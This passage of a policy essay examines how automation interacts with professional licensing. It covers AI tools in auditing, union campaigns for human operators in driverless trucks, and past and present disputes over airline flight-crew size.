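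Partners have never had to check everything in an audit before signing it. On a large audit, dozens of people do the testing, and the partner plans, supervises and reviews their work. Partners have usually done the junior work themselves, so they know how a test can go wrong and what a careless one looks like. Software may do that work more carefully, but a partner who has never done it by hand has less experience to draw on when reviewing it.

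In one of the FRC's examples, an auditor asks an AI tool to assess each of a company's financial controls and then combine the results, but doesn't ask it to look for weaknesses that several controls share. Suppose a manager can both approve new suppliers and release payments. Each control may pass by itself, but the manager can invent a supplier and pay it. The tool has done what the auditor asked, and its summary will look complete. To catch the error, the signer needs to know that an auditor should look at controls together, but doesn't need to know how a language model works.

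For now, most partners probably know that, because they trained before these tools existed. The FRC's guidance mentions that human expertise may erode over time, but treats this as a risk to the organization and sets it aside to focus on the quality of individual audits. That is a sensible limit for a technical guide, but eroded expertise would eventually damage the audits too. Ravindran and colleagues warn that automation particularly threatens entry-level jobs, where future signers learn the work. Inspectors could check for lost expertise before audits suffer by picking a few transactions that the software flagged and the audit team cleared, and asking the partner to explain, without the tool, why they were harmless.

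## Driverless trucks and the campaign for a human in the cab

Audit firms have the exclusive right to sign audits, and they also build much of the software used in them and keep the savings. Truck drivers need a license too, but most of them work for someone else, so if software replaces them, their employer keeps the savings. Their largest union, the International Brotherhood of Teamsters, has campaigned since at least 2023 for human-operator mandates, laws that require a trained person on board an automated vehicle. The legislatures of California and Colorado have each passed a mandate for trucks twice, and the state's governor vetoed it both times.

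### Carriers, drivers and developers

Aurora Innovation, a developer of self-driving trucks, began hauling freight without a driver on the 240-mile route between Dallas and Houston in May 2025. According to *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Jenkins, 2026), Aurora now also runs at night and on routes to Phoenix and Oklahoma City. Its competitor Gatik delivers for PepsiCo, Walmart and Tyson in box trucks, and Kodiak carries sand to oil fields. These fleets are still small. Aurora has about 100 trucks and hopes to have 200 by the end of 2026, Land Line reports.

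The Teamsters, who have 1.3 million members, want a federal rule requiring someone with a commercial driver's license in every automated vehicle. In Axios' *CEO of self-driving truck company rejects Teamsters demand for human operators*, Aurora's chief executive, Chris Urmson, answers that trucking is "a very dangerous job" and that drivers could move into terminal operations or dispatch. Some could, but one dispatcher serves many trucks, so there would not be enough of those jobs for most drivers. A University of Illinois study estimated that driverless trucks could cut transportation costs by 35 percent, and much of that saving would presumably come from drivers' pay. Aurora has put an observer in the cab on one Texas route because a key partner asked for one.

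The American Trucking Associations (ATA), which represents freight carriers, and the Teamsters have both urged Congress to set federal rules for automated vehicles, but they want different rules. The Teamsters want a national requirement for a driver and insist that local communities keep the right to regulate. Carriers gain most from a single rule that lets the same truck cross every state line. UPS, which employs more Teamsters than any other company, belongs to the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association (AVIA), the developers' trade group.

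Employers and license holders rarely split this way in the other professions. A doctor or lawyer who owns a practice can buy the software and keep the fee, but nobody offers a truck driver on wages a share of the machine's output. Drivers also have no licensing board of their own, because state motor vehicle departments issue their licenses. They cannot order a vendor to stop operating, as North Carolina's dentists did with teeth-whitening kiosks, so they have to persuade legislators, governors or judges.

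The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA), which represents drivers who own their trucks, takes another position. It wrote to Congress in March 2026 against the SELF DRIVE Act, a bill to regulate automated vehicles nationally. OOIDA's *Opposition to H.R. 7390, SELF DRIVE Act of 2026* (2026) objects that the bill neither ensures that driverless trucks are safe nor makes companies disclose enough about their performance. The association's magazine, Land Line, covered the complaint in *Don't take the driverless trucking company's word for it, OOIDA says* (2026). Good evidence from a company could meet this objection but not the Teamsters' demand.

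### California's vetoes and the DMV's new rules

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed California's first bill to require a human in the cab, AB 316, in 2023, calling it unnecessary because existing law let the state regulate heavy automated trucks. He vetoed a similar bill, AB 2286, in 2024, complaining that the other side had not accepted several rounds of amendments from his office, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Neither bill would have changed much on the road at the time, because the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) barred all automated vehicles over 10,000 pounds. The Teamsters wanted a mandate in place before that ban ended.

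California's ban on autonomous heavy trucks ended on April 28, 2026. The new rules, summarized in the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026), require a company to test heavy trucks for 500,000 miles with a safety driver and another 500,000 without one before using them commercially. Only 100,000 miles of each phase have to be in California. The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured, evidence-backed argument that its vehicles and operations are safe. The rules still exclude hazardous materials, bulk liquids, oversized loads and household moves, and mostly keep the trucks off roads with speed limits of 25 miles per hour or less.

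The DMV also gained more ways to intervene. Previously it could only suspend or revoke a permit, which it seldom did. It can now penalize a company by cutting its fleet, limiting its hours or roads, or requiring a person in the vehicle again, according to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026).

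The Teamsters sued in August. The Teamsters (2026) argue that the DMV avoided a full economic study by using a procedure meant for changes with less than $50 million in costs or benefits in the first year, and that it claimed the trucks would not eliminate a single job. According to Missoula Current, the union's complaint says the trucks could eventually eliminate more than 200,000 driving jobs in the state.

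An estimate of no lost jobs in the first year is quite plausible, because in August Kodiak had only just received a permit to test with a safety driver on board. But the union also says developers will spend hundreds of millions of dollars to enter the California market, which could exceed the limit even if every driver kept working. The procedural claim therefore looks stronger than the forecast about jobs. If the union wins, the old ban would presumably return until the DMV completed the study and adopted the rules again, which would delay driverless trucks but not require a human in the cab.

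### Colorado's bill and its expiry date

Colorado Governor Jared Polis vetoed a human-in-the-cab mandate in May 2025, although it had passed 55–9 in the House and 27–8 in the Senate, according to Safety+Health's *Colorado governor vetoes bill banning driverless trucks*. Supporters introduced HB 26-1286 in 2026, with sponsors from both parties. According to the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Driving System Commercial Vehicles* (2026), the bill would require a person with a commercial license to ride in the truck, monitor its driving and step in to prevent anything illegal or unsafe. If the cargo were hazardous, that person would have to sit in the driver's seat. The fine would start at $1,000 and double with each offense, reaching $512,000 for the tenth.

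The mandate would have expired in September 2031. Ten months earlier, the head of the state patrol would have reported on its effects on safety and recommended whether to keep it. Few licensing laws have an expiry date, which puts the burden on those who want to extend the rule. But the mandate would have kept driverless trucks out of Colorado, so the patrol would have had little to study there and would have had to rely on evidence from Texas.

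The AVIA argued that the bill would "effectively prohibit" autonomous trucking. AVIA (2026) is right about the economics, because a carrier that pays for both a driver and a self-driving system spends more than one that pays only a driver. If the law requires a human driver, developers can sell their systems only as safety devices, while their customers want to save on wages.

The state patrol and the transportation department also testified against the bill, while the Teamsters and the AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, testified for it, according to the Colorado Senate Transportation & Energy Committee's *Bill Summary for HB26-1286* (2026). The two agencies earn nothing from driverless trucks, so their testimony carries more weight than the industry's, but they answer to the governor, who had already vetoed a similar bill.

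Polis vetoed the bill on May 28, writing that it could leave Coloradans behind on technology that would eventually make travel safer. He also cited human error as the leading cause of crashes, according to Kiowa County Press' *Governor Polis vetoes 4 bills passed by Colorado Legislature* (2026). That is a reason to expect safer trucks in the future, but it does not show that today's are safer. His office had offered to accept requiring a human for oversized vehicles, school buses and hazardous cargo, but the offer was rejected, the Miami Herald's *Gov. Jared Polis' first vetoes of year include social media warrants bill* (2026) reports.

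The 2026 bill passed 59–4 and 27–8, well above the two-thirds that each chamber needs to override a veto. But legislators passed it in the last days of the session and had gone home by the time Polis acted. The vetoes in both states also depended on governors whose terms end in January 2027. Xavier Becerra, a candidate to succeed Newsom, promised during the campaign to reverse the DMV's truck rules.

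### Each side blocks the other's bills

The Teamsters have had the least success in Texas, the state with the most driverless freight. HB 4402, which would have required a trained human operator, passed the House transportation committee in spring 2025, just as Aurora was preparing to take drivers out of its trucks, but it never became law. The Teamsters also fought Senate Bill 39, which they said would make it harder to hold the companies liable for crashes. The American Medical Association wants to protect its members from liability for a machine's errors, but drivers who are no longer in the truck don't need that protection. They would rather have the vendor pay in full, since costly crashes make a human driver look cheaper.

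Mandates also failed in Delaware, Indiana and Maryland in 2025. Alaska's House passed one unanimously in 2026, but it stalled in the Senate. Alabama and Iowa considered narrower bills, Alabama's covering only oversized loads and Iowa's only hazardous ones, and neither passed.

The unions had much more success blocking bills than passing their own. Bloomberg Government's *Driverless Car Legalization Push Stalls* (2026) reports that by early May, labor groups had blocked bills that would have benefited developers in at least eight states, including New York, Virginia, Oregon and Maryland. The Teamsters say they will oppose any such bill that lacks a human operator requirement and local control. Blocking a bill gives the union nearly everything a mandate would in states that do not yet permit driverless vehicles, but in states that already do, such as Texas, developers benefit when no bill passes.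 Representative Vince Fong, a California Republican, counts 35 states that allow testing or deployment of autonomous trucks.

### Congress and the highway bill

To deal with the remaining states, Fong has proposed H.R. 4661, the AMERICA DRIVES Act. It covers trucks at Levels 4 and 5, the two highest levels of automation, at which the system does not depend on a person to take over. According to FreightWaves' *Fong bill*, these trucks could operate in interstate commerce "without a human driver on board" and without a remote driver. State driver requirements would no longer apply to them.

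In May 2026 key parts of the bill went into the BUILD America 250 Act, H.R. 8870, a five-year bill that authorizes hundreds of billions of dollars for highways. According to Transport Topics' *What BUILD America 250 Means for Autonomous Trucking*, manufacturers would assume the driver's duties and the Transportation Department would have two years to write national performance standards. The House Transportation Committee approved the act on May 22. Despite its title, *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* (Peters, Fischer and Little, 2026) describes that committee vote. Reports as late as mid-August mention no vote by the full House.

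The highway bill would give labor seats on the panel that helps write the standards, and would create a program of training grants. These are much less than a driver in every cab. It is also unclear how far the bill would override state rules. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* says only that it would potentially preempt at least some of them.

OOIDA had opposed the SELF DRIVE Act in March, but in May it sent Congress a letter titled *Truckers Support the BUILD America 250 Act* (2026). Small truckers may have tolerated driverless trucks to get the rest of the highway bill. The bill's automation provisions also come closer to what the group had asked for, because they would require manufacturers to present a safety case and file reports. Overdrive's *Trucker to Congress* (2026), however, covers a driver who urged lawmakers to rethink the provisions and keep a human on board.

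### Who puts out the warning triangles

One federal rule works like a human-operator mandate, although regulators wrote it without automation in mind. When a truck breaks down on a highway, its driver has ten minutes to set out three warning devices, usually reflective triangles, which a truck with nobody on board cannot do. On a divided highway, the devices go about 10, 100 and 200 feet behind the truck. A car at 65 miles per hour covers 200 feet in about two seconds, so the farthest device gives an approaching driver barely enough time to react.

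Federal rules require drivers to set out warning devices, such as reflective triangles, around a truck stopped on the road. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking, can exempt a company that shows its alternative is at least as safe. In 2023, Aurora and the robotaxi company Waymo asked to use flashing beacons mounted on the cab instead. The agency refused in December 2024, finding that they had not proved the beacons were as safe, and Aurora took it to court. In October 2025, under a new administration, the agency gave Aurora a temporary waiver. The Owner-Operator Independent Drivers Association (OOIDA) has urged the agency not to excuse autonomous trucks from a rule its members have had to follow for years.

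The BUILD America 250 Act would settle the matter in favor of beacons. AVIA supports the change for all trucks, arguing that human drivers now have to walk in or beside traffic to place warning triangles. This is its best argument because it would hold even if nobody ever built a driverless truck. But a driver can put a triangle before a bend or the crest of a hill, where approaching cars will see it in time, while a beacon is visible only when the truck is. Engineers could compare the two devices by recording how far away approaching drivers slow down or change lanes. The FMCSA's standard of equal safety, which a machine can meet, calls for that kind of comparison.

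### From the cab to the control room

People still support driverless vehicles remotely. California's rules distinguish remote drivers, who steer and brake a vehicle in real time, from remote assistants, who give it information or a new goal when it meets a situation it cannot handle. The vehicle continues to drive itself while it receives assistance. Waymo told Congress that its remote assistance staff, some of whom work in the Philippines, do not steer its cars.

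California's DMV first proposed requiring a special permit for both remote drivers and remote assistants. The final rules require one only for remote drivers, and assistants need just an ordinary license, according to Sidley's *California Finalizes a New Regulatory Regime for Testing and Deploying Autonomous Vehicles* (2026). The department told legislators that a foreign license counts. Remote drivers of heavy trucks must also obey the same limit as drivers in the cab, 11 hours of driving within a 14-hour shift.

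State Senator Dave Cortese's bill, SB 1246, tried to go much further. As it stood in March 2026, it would have required remote assistants as well as remote drivers to live in the United States and hold the California license that a human driver of the same vehicle needs, which for a heavy truck is a commercial license. It would also have required at least one remote worker for every three vehicles, but only for vehicles that carry passengers. SEIU California, a service workers' union, sponsored the bill, and the Teamsters, the state's firefighters and the National Safety Council supported it. Aurora, Gatik and Kodiak opposed it, as did the United Spinal Association, which represents people with spinal cord injuries. Each side therefore included both groups with an economic stake and groups with a public-interest argument, which Yandle calls bootleggers and Baptists.

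Supporters pointed to a power cut in San Francisco on December 20, 2025, when Waymo's cars stopped for two minutes or more 1,593 times and a dispatcher spent 53 minutes on hold. The ratio of assistants to cars matters in such a failure because many cars need help at once. On a normal day few do, so one assistant can look after dozens. If 1,000 cars stop at once and each takes five minutes to clear, one assistant for every three cars can clear them all in about 15 minutes, while one for every thirty takes two and a half hours.

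The legislature loosened the ratio to one for every five vehicles, then removed it. In July the bill still contained a definition from the deleted passage that no longer had any effect, according to the California Assembly Committee on Communications and Conveyance's *SB 1246 (Cortese)* (2026). Newsom signed the bill on September 30, and it takes effect in July 2028. According to CalMatters' *SB 1246* (2026), companies must have enough communications capacity for the most remote sessions they could need at one time, send technicians to crashes immediately, and report response times to the DMV every quarter. The requirements to be in the United States and hold the right class of license apply only to remote drivers.

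This looks like a trade, though the public record does not show who agreed to what. The unions gave up the ratio and the licensing of assistants, and SEIU kept supporting the bill. The developers accepted emergency duties after calling a stricter version unworkable. The surviving licensing rule will cover few people as long as companies leave the steering to the car, as Waymo says it does. The capacity rule could do more if the DMV checks how each company calculates its busiest moment.

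A person in a control room is also a different safeguard from one in the cab. A remote assistant usually steps in when the vehicle signals for help, so a vehicle that doesn't detect a problem may not get any. In October 2023 a human driver knocked a pedestrian into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which stopped, then drove on and dragged the pedestrian 20 feet. Remote staff did not prevent the dragging, and a safety driver might well have kept the car where it was. The DMV revoked Cruise's permit after allegations that the company had stopped its video of the crash before the dragging, and Cruise never carried passengers without a driver again.

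Platooning would also let one person operate several trucks. A driver controls the lead truck, and a second truck follows automatically through an electronic link. In a federally funded project on Interstate 70 between Columbus and Indianapolis, the second truck still has a driver as a precaution.

### What the safety record can show

Developers say their vehicles have driven more than 360 million autonomous miles on American roads, 2.5 times the total a year earlier, according to *BUILD America 250 Act*, an industry opinion piece in the Washington Examiner. Companies must file crash reports with the federal government, whoever was at fault. The California Assembly Transportation Committee's paper counts 218 injury crashes and two deaths since 2021, and classes 183 of those crashes as minor and seven as serious.

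Two deaths in 360 million miles is fewer than the roughly four expected at the American average of about 1.2 deaths per 100 million miles. But vehicles no safer than average would have about one chance in five of two deaths or fewer over that distance. The average is also a poor comparison because it includes old cars, drunk drivers and rural roads at night.

For trucks, the bigger problem is that these figures pool all automated vehicles, and Waymo's robotaxis account for a large part of them. Waymo drove 61.5 million miles in California alone between 2023 and September 2025, when the state allowed no heavy driverless trucks. A robotaxi's record on city streets is weak evidence of the safety of a truck that weighs up to 80,000 pounds, needs far longer to stop and spends most of its time on interstates. The AVIA's letter to Colorado's senators asserts that autonomous trucks operate safely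 but gives no separate figures for them. The federal crash reports do not include miles driven, so nobody can calculate a crash rate from them alone.

A useful safety comparison would match driverless trucks with human-driven ones on the same highways, in the same weather and at the same hours, because developers choose where and when their trucks run. A Teamsters official said in 2025 that the trucks could not drive in most bad weather. If they stay parked in storms, they will have fewer crashes than human drivers who don't, even if they drive no better.

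Fatal crashes are also too rare for a small fleet's record to be good evidence that it is safer than human drivers. Human-driven heavy trucks are in roughly two fatal crashes per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 trucks that each covered 100,000 miles a year would drive 10 million miles, and if it were as safe as human drivers, it would have an 82 percent chance of finishing the year without a fatal crash.

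### Which rules a safer truck could satisfy

| Proposal | What it requires | Could a truck prove it needs no driver? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texas HB 4402 and California AB 2286 | A human on board | No | Failed, vetoed |
| Colorado HB 26-1286 | A licensed driver on board until September 2031 | No, but the law would expire | Vetoed |
| Polis's counteroffer | A human for school buses, oversized vehicles and hazardous cargo | No | Rejected |
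| California DMV rules | A million test miles and a safety case | Yes | Adopted, challenged in court |
| BUILD America 250 Act | National performance standards | Yes, once the department writes them | Approved in committee |

The Teamsters' mandates would apply no matter how safe the trucks became. Safety can justify part of this requirement, because a person on board also checks the load, talks to the police and deals with a burst tire. Airline pilots' unions likewise defend a second pilot partly for emergencies. But the Teamsters also say openly that they are defending jobs, which driverless trucks threaten however safe they are. If jobs are the main reason, retraining or payments to displaced drivers would address the loss more directly than requiring a licensed person in the cab, and would not delay any reduction in crashes. The training grants in the highway bill are a small step toward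 this.

California's mileage test is weak because it is easy to pass. A truck ten times as deadly as a human-driven one would still have about a 90 percent chance of completing its 500,000 driverless miles without a fatal crash. Catching unsafe trucks therefore depends on the safety case, how closely the DMV reads it, and the reports of hard braking, system failures and stranded vehicles that the new rules require.

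Voters may care more about credible safety testing than about keeping a driver in the cab. The Teamsters cite a poll in which four in five Californians favored a human safety operator. A national poll for Advocates for Highway and Auto Safety, which is wary of the technology, found that 85 percent of people were concerned about driverless trucks, but 61 percent said minimum government safety requirements for the companies would address their concerns about driverless vehicles.

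Such a requirement could use injury crashes, which are about 20 times as common as fatal ones. If Aurora's planned 200 trucks each drove 100,000 miles a year and were no safer than human-driven trucks, they would be in about eight injury crashes a year. The chance of two or fewer would be just over 1 percent. Two or fewer in one year would therefore be strong evidence that the trucks were safer, provided someone other than Aurora checked the result against human-driven trucks on the same routes.

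## Airline pilots and the size of the flight crew

The Teamsters have taken their case for a human in the cab to legislators, governors and a court, but airline pilots' two biggest disputes over crew size went to technical bodies. In 1981 the main American pilots' union wanted a third person in the cockpit of new airliners, but a presidential task force concluded that two were enough. In 2025 European researchers studied a plan to leave one pilot at the controls during cruise and could not show that it would be as safe as having two, so the unions have won that dispute for now.

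### What the flight engineer did

The third crew member on a large propeller airliner was usually a flight engineer, who watched a panel of gauges and managed engine power, fuel and other systems. In 1948 regulators required one on every transport plane with a takeoff weight above 80,000 pounds. The Air Line Pilots Association (ALPA) had argued that two people were too few to handle crowded skies and complex four-engine planes. Lockheed supported ALPA because Lockheed's Constellation needed a flight engineer, whereas Douglas had designed the competing DC-6 for a crew of two. According to ALPA's *Flying the Line, Vol. 2*, Lockheed's reasons were purely economic. This coalition between a manufacturer and a profession protected Lockheed's sales and crew members' jobs, whether or not it made passengers safer.

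Jet engines needed less adjustment in flight, and automatic systems took over much of the work at the engineer's panel. In 1965 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) replaced the weight limit with a workload test of whether the proposed crew could fly, navigate, avoid other aircraft and handle emergencies. Douglas had apparently planned around the old limit. A company newsletter listed the first DC-9 at 78,500 pounds, but the model weighed more than 80,000 by the time Delta received one.

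Boeing's 737 was also approved for a crew of two, but labor contracts kept a third pilot on it at several airlines. According to ALPA's own history, this pilot had nothing to do, and the union struggled to get the airlines to assign him "meaningful duties". United's union leaders knew that many junior pilots would lose their jobs if the 737 flew with two. Delta's pilots, who already flew the DC-9 that way, saw no problem. When a Delta union committee polled 75 of them after a year, two wanted a third pilot. Arbitrators kept three pilots at United in 1970 but allowed two at Aloha Airlines in 1971. Wien Air Alaska's pilots struck for almost 22 months over crew size and other grievances, and returned to work in 1979 with two pilots on the 737.

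### A walkout traded for a hearing

In August 1980 the FAA approved the DC-9-80, a longer version of the DC-9, for two pilots. ALPA's president, J.J. O'Donnell, responded by preparing a nationwide walkout, although he later said he never meant to carry it out. He had quietly helped Ronald Reagan's presidential campaign, and he understood that Reagan's staff would arrange a review of crew size in return. In February 1981 the union called off the walkout. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Inside Report (6)*, the union had won a promise that a presidential commission would decide the issue instead of the FAA.

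This trade was between the union and the administration. The manufacturers could only lose from a review, since the DC-9-80 was already approved, but they defended their planes at the hearings. They had a lot at stake because Boeing had planned its 757 and 767 for two pilots. Eastern Air Lines, the 757's first customer, nearly got a version with a third crew seat, according to Key.Aero's *How the 757 nearly became a three-crew airliner*.

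Reagan appointed three people with technical backgrounds: a former head of the FAA, a NASA pilot and an Air Force general. They had 120 days. They borrowed experts from NASA and the Air Force, rode in cockpits on dozens of flights and held ten days of hearings.

### The evidence in 1981

In *Report of the President's Task Force on Aircraft Crew Complement*, McLucas, Drinkwater and Leaf (1981) reviewed earlier safety studies and found that Boeing's favored a crew of two and the union's favored a crew of three. They then compiled their own list of 230 accidents on US passenger jets from 1971 to 1980. Investigators had named a crew member's actions as a cause or factor in 74 of these.

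| Accident rate, 1971–1980 | Two-person crews | Three-person crews |
|---|---|---|
| All accidents, per million departures | 2.86 | 6.28 |
| Crew-related, per million departures | 1.46 | 1.73 |
| All accidents, per million hours | 3.09 | 3.47 |
| Crew-related, per million hours | 1.58 | 0.96 |

Two-person planes had a lower rate of crew-related accidents per departure than three-person planes but a higher rate per hour, because three-person planes flew longer routes, averaging about 1.8 hours against 0.9. The task force thought departures were the better measure because most accidents happen near airports. Only the difference in the first row was statistically significant, and turbulence injuries on Boeing 747s accounted for most of it.

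The lack of a significant difference is weak evidence that two-person and three-person crews were equally safe. The rates imply about 23 crew-related accidents with two-person crews and 51 with three. With so few accidents, the true rate per departure for two-person crews could plausibly have been from half the three-person rate to nearly 40 percent above it. These figures were too weak to support the task force's conclusion that two-person planes were "at least as safe", though two-person jets had by then made more than 19 million departures without any sign of a serious problem.

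ALPA's best evidence came from a confidential reporting system that NASA ran for pilots and air traffic controllers. Two-person crews reported straying from their assigned altitude significantly more often than three-person crews. When three-person crews reported a near-collision that they had seen coming in time to act, the third crew member had spotted the other plane first in 37 percent of cases. The task force gave this evidence little weight because the reports were voluntary and unverified, often omitted the crew's size, and did not match the accident or violation records.

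It also noted that the third crew member had warned the pilot of a deviation in only two of 12 approach and landing accidents involving three-person crews. This is a poor argument against the third crew member, because a list of accidents leaves out every flight on which a warning prevented one.

Pilots occasionally collapse or fall ill in flight. The task force found 59 such cases on US airlines between 1971 and 1980, 10 of them on two-person planes, and none had led to a fatal accident on a scheduled flight. Manufacturers argued that two-person planes had an advantage in such cases. The remaining pilot could reach every control, whereas losing a flight engineer left a panel unattended.

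The task force unanimously found the DC-9-80 safe with two pilots and saw no safety reason for a third on the 757, the 767 or the Airbus A310. The FAA still had to test the Boeing planes before approving them.

### What the union got

The pilots lost on the main question, but they gained a voice in certifying new aircraft, better access to the FAA, and an end to the agency's attempt to use cockpit voice recordings to punish pilots. The task force also recommended adding working airline pilots to certification teams and strengthening immunity for people who report their own mistakes. ALPA later called these gains "window dressing", but they gave pilots influence over aircraft design and how mistakes are reported. The ruling also ended the long quarrel between the United and Delta pilots.

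O'Donnell lost the union's presidency in 1982, partly over his handling of the walkout. Tom Ashwood, the union's former secretary, called the review a "set-up" with a result known in advance. The administration did choose the members, but their conclusion matched a 1978 FAA study and the experience of Delta's pilots, so it can be explained without a conspiracy. ALPA now gives a different account in *Aviation's Safeguard*, writing that it accepted two-person crews only after they were "rigorously tested and proven to be safe".

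### Accidents after the flight engineers left

The rate of fatal accidents kept falling as airlines gradually retired planes with three-person crews. Smaller crews therefore did not cause a disaster, but it is unclear what a third person would have added, because the newer planes also had better engines, collision warnings and ground-proximity alarms, and airlines had improved their training.

Two crashes allow a closer comparison of two-person and three-person crews. In August 1987 a Northwest Airlines crew in Detroit took off without extending the wing flaps, and the crash killed 156 people. The plane, a version of the DC-9-80, had two pilots and no flight engineer. Although a third crew member might well have caught the mistake, a Delta crew in Dallas made the same one a year later in a Boeing 727 with a flight engineer on board, and 14 people died. The alarm that should have warned the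 pilots failed in both planes.

### One pilot at the controls, one asleep

On long flights, airlines carry extra pilots so that some can rest while two stay at the controls. Manufacturers have proposed letting one pilot fly alone during cruise while the other sleeps, with both at the controls for takeoff and landing. European regulators call this extended minimum-crew operations. Reuters reported in 2021 that Airbus was working with Cathay Pacific to introduce it on the A350.

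On a 12-hour flight with nine hours of cruise, three pilots taking turns can each sleep for three hours, and the airline pays for 36 pilot-hours. Two pilots taking turns could each sleep for four and a half hours, and the airline would pay for only 24 pilot-hours, but each pilot would also spend four and a half hours alone in the cockpit.

Pilots' unions are campaigning against smaller flight crews under the slogan "Safety Starts with 2". The International Transport Workers' Federation (ITF) has brought cabin crew, ground staff, air traffic controllers and engineers into the campaign, according to its *Aviation workers unite to keep two pilots on every flight*. In *Safety Starts With 2*, the ITF calls smaller crews "cost-cutting sold as innovation" and warns that the cabin, the ramp and the control tower would be next, so it is openly arguing about jobs as well as safety. The Air Line Pilots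 Association (ALPA) concentrates on safety, and argued in *A Gamble with Safety* (2024) that having two pilots on the flight deck is key to it.

### The European study

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) commissioned a group led by the Royal Netherlands Aerospace Centre to study whether flying with one pilot in cruise could be at least as safe as flying with two. The group had to build a framework for assessing the risks and examine the main hazards and possible remedies. The group's *Report on the preliminary safety risk identification for SiPOs* (Rutten, Roelen and van Droogenbroeck, 2025) gives a preliminary list of hazards for flights with a single pilot from takeoff to landing.

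The pilot at the controls may become drowsy while the other rests, with nobody to talk to and little to do. A resting pilot woken by an emergency will be groggy for a while, a state called sleep inertia, and may have to take over the plane in that state. The group covered these subjects in a separate report, *Ancillary Report on Task 4 "Duration of sleep inertia"* (Rutten, Fischer and colleagues, 2025).

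Incapacitation is rarer but harder to deal with. The 1981 figures suggest roughly one reported case for every three million hours of pilot duty in two-person crews. If airlines flew ten million hours a year with one pilot at the controls, there would be three or four cases a year with nobody else awake in the cockpit. Aircraft designers must normally show that any system failure that would cause a crash is likely less than once in a billion flight hours. Flying with one pilot at the controls would meet the same standard only if the system that detects the collapse and wakes the other pilot, or flies the plane until that pilot is ready, failed in no more than about one case in 300.

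The third hazard is the loss of cross-checking. In a normal cockpit one pilot flies and the other monitors, so they have a good chance of noticing a wrong altitude typed into the autopilot. A lone pilot has to catch such mistakes without help, and equipment-fault alarms won't always detect them because the equipment may be working properly.

In June 2025 EASA published its conclusion that, with current cockpits, equivalent safety "cannot be sufficiently demonstrated" (AIN, *EASA Pauses Its Single-Pilot Operations Research*, 2025). The agency put the burden of proof on those who wanted the change, and the manufacturers had not met it. The researchers did not show that flying with one pilot is more dangerous.

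EASA then paused its work on new rules. Before it reconsiders, it wants cockpits that can manage a pilot's workload, monitor the pilot's health, recognize security threats and back up the pilot automatically, according to AVweb's *EASA Pulls Back On Single-Pilot Ops*. The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots' unions, said the idea had stalled for now. The pilots' international federation, IFALPA, presented the finding to the assembly of the International Civil Aviation Organization, the UN's aviation agency, and questioned whether the new risks could ever be managed well enough.

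The agency is still interested in automation. Ryan (2026), in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*, reports that it is moving toward specific requirements for AI in different areas of aviation. These could eventually give manufacturers a way to prove the kind of cockpit the agency described.

### Reports, investigations and simulator checks

Both reviews could draw on a system of oversight that most of the professions in earlier sections lack. U.S. airlines must immediately notify the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) of accidents and certain serious incidents, including any in which illness or injury stops a required crew member from working. European law requires pilots and others to report many kinds of safety problems, usually within 72 hours.

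The NTSB investigates accidents but does not write the rules or punish anyone. Manufacturers, airlines and unions can join an investigation and supply experts, but the board decides the probable cause. Its independence matters because the FAA, which approved the plane and supervises the airline, may have made a mistake.

Voluntary reports record some of the mistakes that end harmlessly. NASA removes the names from reports before sharing them, and the FAA generally waives penalties for accidental violations that pilots report promptly. A pilot who misheard an altitude therefore has a reason to admit it. If 50 pilots report the same mistake at one airport, the FAA can change the procedure there.

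Airlines also test their pilots regularly, usually in simulators, where the pilots practice handling engine failures, a colleague's collapse and other events they may never face in service. If an examiner fails a pilot, that pilot cannot fly passengers until passing. The test covers the crew and the machine working together, which is closer to the real task than testing either alone.

The task force complained that accident data were scattered and inconsistent, and that investigators' reports described what had happened but not why. None of the reports on the 74 crew-related accidents considered crew size as a cause. Fatigue is still hard to measure. *Survey Finds Widespread Fatigue Among European Airline Pilots* (Walsh 2026) reports that nearly 77 percent of pilots surveyed had experienced microsleeps in the cockpit in the previous four weeks. Many fly tired because they fear sanctions,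 according to *ECA sieht kaum Fortschritte beim Ermüdungsmanagement der Airlines*, an article on the German site airliners.de.

The European Cockpit Association ran the survey and has an interest in the result, and tired pilots may have been more likely to answer. But even a much lower figure would be worrying. Supporters of smaller crews could reply that longer sleep in a bunk would help. However, a second pilot can notice a colleague nodding off, which a machine would have to do for a lone pilot.

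### Evidence or union strength

Union strength kept a third person in some 737 cockpits for more than a decade after the FAA had decided that two were enough, and it won the pilots a hearing in 1981. But it could not change the answer once the question went to people outside the industry. The union was also weaker than it looked, because its members disagreed and O'Donnell did not believe they would carry out the walkout.

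The cause of the 2025 result is harder to identify, because the evidence and the unions supported the same conclusion. Unions had opposed the idea for years while EASA was still exploring it, and Dubois described the report in Aviation Week's *Daily Memo* as a "change of heart" by the agency. This suggests that the study mattered more than the unions' campaign, although political pressure may have made a cautious conclusion easier to accept.

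The burden of proof probably mattered as much as either. In 1981 the FAA had already approved the plane, jets with two-person crews had a long record, and the union had to show that a third person made flying safer. In 2025 manufacturers had to show that removing a pilot did not make flying less safe, and no airline had a record of flying passengers that way. If the 1981 task force had required the same proof of equal safety, its accident figures alone would not have been enough.

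Manufacturers could gather some of the missing evidence without putting passengers at risk. They could let pilots fall asleep in a simulator, wake them to handle an emergency, and compare their performance with that of a normal crew. They could also install the monitoring systems on flights that still have two pilots at the controls, and count how often the systems miss a drowsy pilot or raise a false alarm.

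Good results might satisfy EASA but not the unions. In 1981 ALPA conceded that a third crew member might someday become unnecessary, but the current campaign demands at least two pilots on "every stage of flight" and makes no exception for better cockpits.

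## Joint bodies funded or run by AI companies and professions

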